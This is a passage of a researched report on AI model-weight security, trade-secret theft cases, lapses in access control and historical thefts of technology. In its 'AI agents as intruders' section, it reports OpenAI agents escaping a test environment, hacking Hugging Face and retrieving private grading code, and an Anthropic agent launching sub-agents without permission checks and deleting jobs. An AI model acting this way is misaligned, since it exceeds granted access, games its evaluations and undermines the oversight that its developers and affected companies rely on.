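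In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on August 20. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria ruled that the evidence for this was insufficient. The theft convictions stand, although Ding is appealing.

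On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the additional fine at $2,500, while Business Today puts it at $25,000. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. In October, the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions covered five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer*). A government can impose sanctions without proving its case to a jury, so it can still use them when a criminal charge of espionage fails.

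The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says that prosecutors had tied Ding to Chinese technology companies, which are legally distinct from the state. The ruling therefore leaves open whether the Chinese government was interested in the documents. The distinction between company and state matters less to a developer trying to keep a secret than it did in court, because the documents would have been equally useful to either.

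Chhabria found that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That finding helped Ding's defence against the espionage charges, but it reflects badly on security, because a disorganised employee was able to copy confidential files for about a year at one of the world's richest technology companies. An insider trained and supported by an intelligence agency would presumably have done better.

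### xAI's lawsuits

Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring away xAI's employees and encouraging them to bring confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. Lin wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). xAI had separately sued a former engineer who intended to join OpenAI.

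The revised case concentrated on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer on xAI's Grok chatbot. Lin dismissed it in June, this time for good. xAI had not shown that OpenAI persuaded Li to reveal secrets or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have revealed any, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Lin reasoned that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

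Lin ruled only on OpenAI's responsibility and did not decide whether any of xAI's secrets had left the company. The rulings show how hard it is to act against the company that might benefit from a secret. A developer can sue an employee who copies files, but to win against a rival, it has to prove what the rival's managers asked for or knew, and the rival holds most of that evidence. The law therefore protects algorithmic insights only weakly.

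### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and limited it to selected defenders. That same month, contractors outside that group, at companies that Anthropic pays to label data, gained access to it. They got an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model, through a flaw in a data collection platform. The key worked for several models and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not get the weights or any customer data.

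This was much less serious than a theft of weights because Anthropic could end it by cancelling the key. But a list of approved users is one of the main forms of voluntary restraint, and this one failed almost immediately, through a supplier that had no say in who was on it. The 90-minute response was impressive, but the two weeks before it are a better guide to how long a more discreet user might have kept access.

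In a second failure, which involved far more people, contractors who rate Claude's answers used it from May 2025 to April 2026 without the filters that block dangerous requests about biology. According to ai.rud.is, roughly 50,000 people, vetted only by the companies that employed them, had about 133 million exchanges with the model. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no sign of worrying misuse in the 62 it flagged, leaving aside authorised tests. Nobody stole anything, but these outsiders could use the model without one of its main safeguards, which is part of what a thief would gain.

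### AI agents as intruders

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, in what OpenAI called an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026). On July 19 five agents also built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change the settings of an evaluation and retrieve private grading code. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI's account of this in *AI #195* in November.

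The account mentions settings and grading code, but not weights. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in and concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Still, software that OpenAI was supposed to be testing in isolation ran commands on its research machines. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out of a company as an insider. This incident makes that idea look less speculative, even though these agents apparently had a different aim.

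Anthropic had a smaller incident on a group of computers that held very sensitive resources. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task there. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared, according to ai.rud.is. The company thinks the agent made an honest mistake, but it has no monitoring record to check this against. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the deletion, though its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive machines.

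An agent that had copied something instead of deleting it would have been harder to notice. Staff controls such as background checks and training have no equivalent for agents, so companies rely more on limiting agents' access and recording their actions.

### The December 2026 assessments

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

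Journalists were slightly too generous when they took this to mean that the companies can stop criminals but not governments. SL3 is the level designed to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, so a company just below it has gaps in its protection against them too.

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair criticism of the assessments' precision, because many of RAND's requirements concern things that outsiders cannot easily see, such as how many copies of the weights exist or whether a second person really reads a request before approving it. An outside reviewer might overlook a weakness as easily as a good control. Faisal adds that Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's report.

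The objection does little to support the larger claim, though. Anthropic has not said that it meets the requirements of SL4, the lowest level meant to stop state operations. Thiergart's 2025 estimate, which put most frontier developers at around SL2 or SL3, is also close to the new one. Since then, the companies' models have become much more valuable to steal, while their security has either improved only modestly or improved more than outsiders can see.

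Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on protecting their models did not match what they say about the models' dangers, and that the government should require them to do more. Rosen said this would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. These measures could slow the development of new models, which helps explain why two companies racing each other have not taken them.

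### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 contains the most detailed public statement by a developer about the security of its model weights. It describes AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard in Anthropic's safety policy that is distinct from RAND's SL3. Anthropic first applied the standard as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and conceded that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

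ASL-3 is meant to protect the weights from criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that combine several software flaws known only to them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop such attackers.

The two scales cover mostly the same attackers, but RAND expects a company at SL3 to defend against insiders, while ASL-3 excludes the most capable insiders. Anthropic could therefore meet its own standard and still fall just short of RAND's, in which case the company's claims and the December assessments could both be correct.

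The Risk Report lists ten controls, including egress limits, approval by two people for access to the weights, allowlisting, hardware keys, a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts, and central monitoring for unusual behaviour. RAND recommends most of these measures, but readers cannot tell from their names how strict they are. Depending on how it is set, an egress limit could make a theft take 20 years or an afternoon. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version, and ai.rud.is points out that readers cannot tell which six. The secrecy is understandable, because a list of weak points would help an attacker, but it prevents outsiders from judging how secure the system is.

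Anthropic expects protecting the weights to become harder, for three reasons.

As an AI company adds computing power, it stores its model weights in more data centres, run by providers whose security varies. Suppose each site had a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one loss would be about 5% with five sites and about 39% with 50. Real sites share software and staff, so the risks are not independent, but a company with ten times as many sites cannot keep its overall risk from rising if it protects each new site only as well as the old ones.

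Anthropic also argues that models are improving faster than defences, so that attackers become more skilled than the security was built to handle. RAND's levels are based on fixed classes of attacker. If a criminal group with a good model can do what only a state could do in 2024, a company at SL3 is less protected than it was, even if its security hasn't changed. Defenders can use the same models, but attackers need only one unrepaired flaw.

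The last reason is that the incentive to steal weights grows as distillation and other ways of obtaining a model's abilities become harder. This is an argument for improving weight security before, or at least alongside, defences against distillation.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) found some of the revelations alarming but was moderately reassured, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and less willingness to admit them. This reading is sensible if Anthropic has not left out the worst mistakes. It also means that counting known incidents is a poor way to compare companies, because those that publish most will look worst.

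### Weights on other companies' computers

Anthropic runs much of its service on computers owned by cloud companies, including Amazon and Google. In late 2025 a critic on an online AI safety forum argued that this meant Anthropic was probably breaking its own security standard, ASL-3, under which it promises to protect against corporate espionage. The critic reasoned that the weights can be no safer than the data centres that hold them. Amazon and Google build competing models, employ excellent engineers and control the buildings, so the critic questioned whether Anthropic could stop either company from taking the weights.

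An Anthropic employee replied that, as far as they knew, the company was highly protected against the attackers its standard covers and broadly followed the standard in letter and spirit. The employee counted among those attackers a cloud company's staff with physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. Anthropic would still treat a theft by an attacker outside the standard as a security incident, the employee added. The employee was giving a personal impression and had not followed every detail of how the company checked its partners' controls.

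Much of the disagreement is about who counts as an insider. Shortly before it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic changed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, having previously excluded only the most sophisticated ones working for states. Anthropic has therefore promised protection against a senior engineer at a cloud company if that engineer counts as a corporate spy, but not if the engineer counts as a sophisticated insider. Calling the engineer an insider stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, since the engineer works for another company, but the standard's wording allows it.

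A cloud company would also risk a great deal by stealing from a major customer. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and discovery would damage their business with their other cloud customers. An employee acting alone or for a foreign government has less to lose and is the more realistic danger. Neither side has published enough about data-centre controls to show whether they would stop such a person. Anthropic's later remark about uneven security among its providers suggests the critic was right to worry about them, though the charge of breaking the standard remains unproven.

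### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

The December reviews cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, and much less is public about other developers. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can stop the most capable attackers, but it cannot inspect its competitors' systems. It also has an interest in presenting its own shortcomings as normal.

Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, so it depends less on other companies than Anthropic does. It has also long defended itself against state hackers. Ding, an employee, still managed to take large amounts of confidential material, although this was before AI companies began to take the threat from insiders as seriously as they do now. Meta gave away the weights of its main Llama models, so thieves had little reason to steal them.

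Most of the evidence on xAI and DeepSeek comes from accidents. In July 2025 an American government employee mistakenly published a key that gave access to more than 50 of xAI's models. Six months earlier, the security company Wiz had found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with over a million lines of records that included users' conversations and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. No one has reported that either accident exposed weights, but a company at SL2 should not make a mistake as basic as leaving a database unprotected.

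Many Chinese developers publish their best models, so the main things left to steal from them are their research and the weights of unreleased models. Their security would also matter to American developers if a Chinese developer ever obtained a stolen American model. That developer would have to guard the copy against criminals, its own employees and other governments, and the model could be stolen again if it were less careful than the original developer.

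## What earlier thefts of technology did to efforts at restraint

No developer has publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, so the best evidence about the effects of such a theft comes from other technologies. Since 1939, people have tried and failed to keep control of nuclear physics results, bomb designs, uranium centrifuges, a bomber and a set of hacking tools. These cases can't be used to estimate how often secrecy fails, because secrets that are kept rarely become well known. They are more useful for judging how much someone who obtains a technology this way gains, and how much work they still have to do.

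### Fission research, 1939 to 1942

In January 1939 physicists in America learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split, or fission, released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933 and wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing about them. He nearly persuaded them, as Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret*.

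In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was one of only two measuring whether fission releases neutrons, and said that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on a plan. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and they published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Enrico Fermi, who was making the same measurement at Columbia University, thought this left no secret to keep. Szilard wanted the Americans to stay silent anyway. He reasoned that they would know Joliot-Curie's results while he did not know theirs, and that he would eventually have to join them in staying silent.

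By early April Szilard's allies had won over leading British physicists, another American laboratory and, despite his doubts, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. Under their plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Joliot-Curie refused, partly because a news service had wrongly suggested that Americans had already announced the main result. His group also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke it, and they expected nuclear power to arrive long before nuclear weapons.

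The Americans then gave up and published too. On April 22 the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Germany already had excellent physicists, and they got the result from a journal, not through theft. No one knows how much time this saved them.

Voluntary silence worked better a year later, when the war had changed people's minds. Fermi's group found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good moderator, the material that slows neutrons so a reactor can run. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested withholding the figure, but eventually agreed. German scientists measured carbon themselves, got it wrong, and switched to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. By the summer of 1940 a committee of physicists was screening American papers on fission,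 with no government involvement. Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. If so, voluntary restraint succeeded impressively, but its success depended on a German mistake that nobody in America could have counted on.

Western scientists' silence about nuclear research also gave the Soviets a clue. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Flerov had a personal reason to notice, because he had helped discover a new kind of uranium fission in 1940. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's leader, later said that the lack of any American response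 to that discovery helped convince the Soviets that America was building a bomb (quoted by JF Ptak Science Books).

Flerov's letter was probably only one of several prompts for the Soviet atomic project. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that a spy sent Moscow a secret British report on the atomic bomb in October 1941, and that Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942 after hearing about German work.

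### Soviet espionage on the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Two of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Other spies supplied data on separating uranium, plans of a plant and a tiny sample of uranium. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of the episode, estimates that the spies passed on about 10,000 pages in total and made up less than 0.1% of the project's workforce.

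The Soviet Union was well placed to use the stolen information. In 1941 two of its physicists had independently calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. Holloway says Fuchs's information mattered most on plutonium, because Soviet scientists had none to test and did not know that it could set off a chain reaction too early.

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb based on the stolen design. Estimates of the time that espionage saved vary:

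- Holloway, in the book *Stalin and the Bomb*, thought the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which implies a saving of about two to three years.
- Flerov, who worked on the programme, put it at one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017). Flerov seemed reluctant to discuss espionage, and Soviet scientists had an interest in playing it down.
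- The historian Michael Gordin questioned whether the spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists had to check so much of the material. Gordin accepted that it saved them a good deal of uncertainty.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* sides with Holloway on the grounds that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. That seems right, although Holloway's figure is an informed guess. Checking took a lot of work partly because Soviet leaders distrusted their own spies. Lavrenty Beria, the security chief, at first suspected that the British report was a trap. Getting the design from two people who did not know about each other helped settle such doubts.

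America had also tried to control the supply of raw material. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. A shortage of uranium hurt the Soviet programme. According to Holloway, a Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and the leader of the Soviet project thought this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. That one find may therefore have saved about as much time as all the spying did, by the lowest estimate other than Gordin's. But Soviet prospectors soon found large deposits in East Germany, and by 1951 the Soviet programme employed more than 600,000 people, many of them miners.

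The stolen design also weakened the uranium controls. The Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so until then it could not have built the simpler kind of bomb that America dropped on Hiroshima. But it could make plutonium from lower-quality ore, and Fuchs and Hall had shown it how to build a plutonium bomb.

American officials disclosed a great deal themselves. In August 1945 the government published an official history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth, which left out technical details but described the methods that had worked. Groves thought only the details were worth protecting. Gordin concluded that Groves's critics, who worried about the general outline, were "more right than wrong". A review of Gordin's book in the Jackson Free Press goes further and says American publications helped the Soviet effort more than anything else.

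The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Even a short delay in the Soviet bomb could have mattered. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South, but he supported one in 1950, partly because he expected Soviet nuclear weapons to deter America from intervening. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that without the spying, the Korean War might have started later or not at all. This is plausible, but it rests on guesses about Stalin's thinking and about when the Soviets would have built the bomb without spying.

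### Khan and the centrifuge

Less than 1% of natural uranium is the type needed for a bomb. A gas centrifuge increases that share by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. In the 1970s Urenco, a joint venture of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, had some of the best centrifuges in the world. The three governments kept the designs secret, and all three had to agree before anyone from another country could work with the designs.

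Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for a Dutch contractor of Urenco from 1972 to 1975, got access to secret centrifuge documents largely by mistake. According to *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, a misunderstanding led the firm to give him secret documents to translate, including details of a German centrifuge, and the firm let him take documents home. He also asked staff to photograph drawings and offered some of them trips to Pakistan. The file contains no sign that he arrived intending to spy. India's nuclear test in 1974 may have changed his mind, and nobody reviewed his access afterwards.

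The firm took Khan off centrifuge work in 1975. He returned to Pakistan that year and kept asking contacts in Europe for more information. The authorities did not grasp how serious the loss was until 1979. A Dutch court later convicted him in his absence, but the verdict was overturned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*.

Pakistan had qualified scientists and a government determined to match India, but no centrifuge industry. It bought many of its centrifuge parts abroad, including 6,200 steel tubes. The time Khan saved Pakistan is hard to estimate, because the country also reportedly received a bomb design from China. Pakistan first tested a nuclear device in 1998, although it could probably have built one years earlier.

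Khan then became a supplier. In 1987 he offered Iran centrifuge designs and a starter kit of components for $3 million, according to Treverton and Arms's *The father of Iran's nuclear programme*. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* names North Korea and Libya as later customers, though Breivik and Toft's *The A.Q. Khan network* notes that North Korea has denied dealing with the network. In October 2003 the authorities stopped the BBC China, a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya gave up its weapons programme that December.

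The customers got very different results. Iran built its first centrifuges from Khan's designs, but did not announce that it had enriched uranium for reactor fuel until 2006, nearly two decades after the offer. Libya spent heavily and never built a bomb. For Urenco's owners, the worst consequence was losing control over who got the designs next. Three governments had agreed to decide together who could see the technology, but Khan, a former translator, chose who received it after the theft.

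### The Soviet copy of the B-29

During the Second World War, America refused Soviet requests for the B-29, its most advanced bomber. In 1944 three American crews made emergency landings in B-29s in the Soviet Far East after missions against Japan. The Soviet Union, then neutral in the war with Japan, kept the aircraft.

Stalin ordered an exact copy of the American B-29 bomber in 1945. Engineers took one aircraft apart to measure and draw its roughly 105,000 parts, flew another and kept a third for reference. They already had an experienced design bureau, led by Andrei Tupolev, and Soviet factories had long built engines descended from American ones. The work was still hard, because American manufacturers measured metal sheet in fractions of an inch and Soviet mills in millimetres, so engineers had to recalculate the strength and weight of many parts. The copy had Soviet engines and guns.

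The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, about two years after Stalin's order. Boeing had taken about as long to get from its first B-29 contract to a first flight. By copying, the Soviet Union avoided the risk of designing a bomber that didn't work and gained modern factories and suppliers, but it built the aircraft no faster than Boeing had. The Tu-4 entered service in 1949. Within two years, jet fighters were shooting down so many B-29s over Korea that America stopped using them in daylight.

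America's refusal to supply the bomber kept it out of Soviet hands only until one that was damaged or short of fuel came down in Soviet territory. The refusal still had some use, because even with a complete aircraft, the Soviet Union needed an entire industry to make more.

### The National Security Agency's hacking tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. In April 2017 the group released one of them, EternalBlue, which used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to take over computers on a network. Twenty-eight days later, attackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a program that locked people's files, demanded payment and spread by itself. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.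 The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

An earlier version of WannaCry, nearly identical but without EternalBlue, had infected only a handful of organisations that spring. With the stolen tool, the ransomware caused a worldwide emergency, and the attackers needed neither a factory nor the skill to discover the flaw themselves. They did make mistakes, and a British researcher stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before it attacked.

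The time the attackers saved is unknown, but finding such a flaw and writing reliable software to exploit it could have taken them many months, and they might not have succeeded. The NotPetya attack of June 2017, which the two governments blamed on Russia, also used EternalBlue and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate.

The NSA had wanted to keep the tools for its own use, but other hackers had obtained some of them before they were published. The security company Symantec later reported that Chinese hackers were using a version of one NSA tool in March 2016, perhaps after studying an NSA attack on Chinese targets. The agency could not get the tools back, but Microsoft fixed the flaw that EternalBlue used. It did so a month before EternalBlue became public, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. WannaCry spread mainly among computers whose owners had not installed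 the update.

### Unwritten skill

The bomb programmes and the bomber took years to copy, while the hacking tools took weeks. Much of the difference comes from tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. A chapter by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) sets out the evidence from nuclear weapons, based partly on interviews with nearly 50 current and retired weapons laboratory staff.

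Even the Manhattan Project's physicists underestimated the work of building a bomb. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, in 1942, provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physics went largely as expected, but shaping explosives, purifying metals and making the parts fit together proved much harder than they had expected.

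Later programmes had to repeat a great deal of this work:

- The Soviet team had Fuchs's detailed description but took four years, slightly longer than the Americans. Its chief designer, Yuli Khariton, said they still had to do all the same calculations and experiments.
- Britain had sent more than 20 people to Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory when they returned. The British copy still took five years. Explosive parts shrank unevenly as they cooled, and engineers filled the gaps with adhesive tape.
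- American officials said Pakistan needed several years to master the bomb design it received from China, even though China had tested it. One of them remarked that a recipe doesn't mean you can "make a cake on the first try".
- Iraq bought advanced furnaces, presses and computer programs from Western companies, but had no bomb by 1991. It lacked skilled people, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed its reactor.

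MacKenzie and Spinardi note limits to this argument. Almost every programme had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium while it designed the bomb, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress judgement that could be learned only through testing. A country content with a crude weapon might also need less skill than one building an arsenal.

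An American experiment in the 1960s supports that last point. A weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design one from public sources, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They produced a design that experts thought would probably work. But they did not have to build it, which the British and Soviet teams had found the hardest part.

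The need for unwritten skill also seems to delay copying more than prevent it. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all succeeded with their first nuclear test. Each success also made the next country's decision to build a bomb easier, because it removed the fear of spending a fortune on something impossible.

### Modern weapons and the limits of espionage

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that military technology has become harder to copy. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018), they say that imperial Germany could match Britain's revolutionary battleship, the Dreadnought, because the technology was simple enough for another industrial country to reproduce. A modern jet fighter is far more complex, and China was still struggling to match America's despite extensive spying. They conclude that imitation no longer saves time or money. In *Is China's Cyberespionage a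 Military Game-Changer?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), they say that a country still needs long and expensive trial and error to build the most advanced weapons.

This argument is persuasive about the gap between the leader and its imitators, but "no longer saves time or money" is too strong. A specialist assessment in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* found that China's weapons had improved mainly because of better manufacturing and access to foreign technology, some of it through espionage. Both claims can be true if stolen designs help a country with good factories build better weapons without making it the leader. China has also kept advancing since the Gillis wrote. In December 2024 it flew two new stealth aircraft in public view, though outsiders cannot tell how much espionage contributed to them.

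### How AI models compare

Model weights share some features with each of these technologies.

| Feature | Model weights | Atomic bomb designs | B-29 | NSA hacking tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a copy | Exact and nearly free | Each country had to build its own bomb | About two years to a first flight | Exact and nearly free |
| Skill needed | Engineers who can run large models | Thousands of specialists | An aircraft industry | A small team of hackers |
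| Scarce physical input | AI chips | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Special materials and machinery | Almost none |
| Checking that it works | Run it | Repeat the experiments, then test a bomb | Fly it | Run it |
| Owner's remedy after a theft | None for the copy, though others can strengthen their defences | None | Better air defences | Help the software's maker fix the flaw |

Using a stolen model is most like using the stolen hacking tools, because whoever has the file has the finished product, including the results of the unwritten skill that went into training it. A thief can also test the model within hours, whereas Soviet scientists spent years checking stolen data that might have been false. A cautious thief might still worry that the developer had tampered with the copy, but could see what it does.

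Stolen weights are harder to defend against than stolen hacking tools. Microsoft could make EternalBlue useless against any computer that installed one update, but a general-purpose model has no single flaw to fix, and if defenders block one use of it, the holder can try another. Weights are also easier to pass on than centrifuges. Khan's network had to manufacture thousands of parts in Malaysia and send them by sea, so the authorities could stop the ship. The holder of stolen weights can pass them to a second buyer on a few hard drives or over a fast connection.

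WannaCry, which used EternalBlue, ran on its victims' own computers, but a frontier model needs expensive chips. A published copy of a frontier model would therefore not let every small criminal group do what a state could do with it.

Training the next model is much more like building a bomb, because a thief still needs chips and experienced people. The Soviet case gives a rough idea of how much stolen knowledge might help a capable rival. If Holloway is right, espionage cut the Soviet delay after the first American test from six or seven years to four, a reduction of a third to about two fifths. The same proportional cut would shorten a nine-month lead in AI by three or four months. The real figure could be very different, since AI companies already share more staff and published research than nuclear programmes did.

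Unwritten skill may also protect AI research less than it protected weapons design. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, as something spies cannot easily steal. That argument was strong when people did nearly all the research. But MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that the line between written and unwritten knowledge moves as people build skills into machines, and a model that can write code, run experiments and diagnose failures has many such skills built in. Khariton could not put his questions to Fuchs's documents, whereas a stolen model could help its new owner's engineers adapt it and perhaps train its successor. It would not contain everything its developer's staff know, but it might replace some of the experience that earlier thieves had to gain for themselves.

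Like plutonium and enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, computing power is a scarce physical input for AI, and governments can try to control who gets it. The United States tried to corner the world's uranium but failed because ore turned up elsewhere. Advanced chips may be easier to control because they have to be manufactured, and very few factories can make them. But they also have millions of ordinary uses, and a thief can rent them.

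Fissile material also has a threshold that chips lack. A country with half the plutonium it needs for a bomb cannot build one, but a thief who is short of chips can usually still run a stolen model in fewer copies. A shortage of chips therefore limits the harm a stolen model can do but does not prevent it.

A shortage of hardware matters more for training a model than for running one, but stolen methods can make up for some of it. Fuchs and Hall similarly helped the Soviet Union build a bomb without the enriched uranium it lacked. Controls on hardware are therefore weaker if developers fail to protect their research, even if no one steals their weights.

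## How companies' safety policies treat theft and unrestrained rivals

In July 2023 seven American AI companies promised the White House that they would invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 made nearly the same promise. Neither agreement set a level of protection, so a company could keep its word by spending a little more on security. Companies' safety policies are more specific, and some describe what the company will do if a competitor ignores limits like its own.

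### From dangerous abilities to security standards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, listed abilities that would make a model dangerous, called capability thresholds, and matched each one to a security standard.

| If a model could | Weight security required |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 |
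| Substantially help a moderately resourced state develop such weapons | ASL-4 |
| Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 |
| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 |

Anthropic already applies ASL-3. It never spelled out ASL-4, except to say that its security part would stop states from stealing the weights.

Anthropic planned to run a full round of tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold since the last round, or after six months of refinements. The testers had to allow for theft, so they used versions of the model without refusal training and left a margin for improvements a thief might make to a stolen copy. If they could not show that the model was safely below a threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it.

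If Anthropic found that a model needed better security than it had, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If those measures failed, it promised to delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

### Insiders outside the standard

Version 2.2 also removed sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the scope of ASL-3. An insider counts as "sophisticated" if they have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights, regardless of skill. ASL-3 therefore left out the people best placed to take the weights, though it still covered employees without such access.

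Anthropic gave separate reasons for its weapons and automated research thresholds. For weapons, it thought the main danger was many people using a model without safeguards. It thought theft was less likely to cause this than a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's refusals on almost any subject. It also argued that so few employees could steal the model that they did not change the risk much. For automated research, it worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require theft.

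The argument about weapons holds if a dishonest employee keeps the copy or sells it to one buyer, but not if the copy reaches the internet, as LLaMA did. Anthropic could not withdraw a leaked file the way it can fix a jailbreak. Giving few employees access makes a leak less likely, but it doesn't limit how many people could use the leaked model.

Even inside Anthropic, people disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard meant. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025 to work on the policy, describes the confusion in a personal essay (Karnofsky, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Some colleagues thought ASL-3 protections should stop even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others interpreted the standard less strictly, and he thinks the company could probably have met that version without its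 egress limits.

Anthropic had already narrowed the policy in October 2024, when it also dropped a promise to protect its less capable models against distillation, because they could not yet do serious harm. It added that distillation remained a concern for more capable models. The current policy does not require protection against distillation, although Anthropic has since reported large campaigns to copy Claude.

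### Escape clauses

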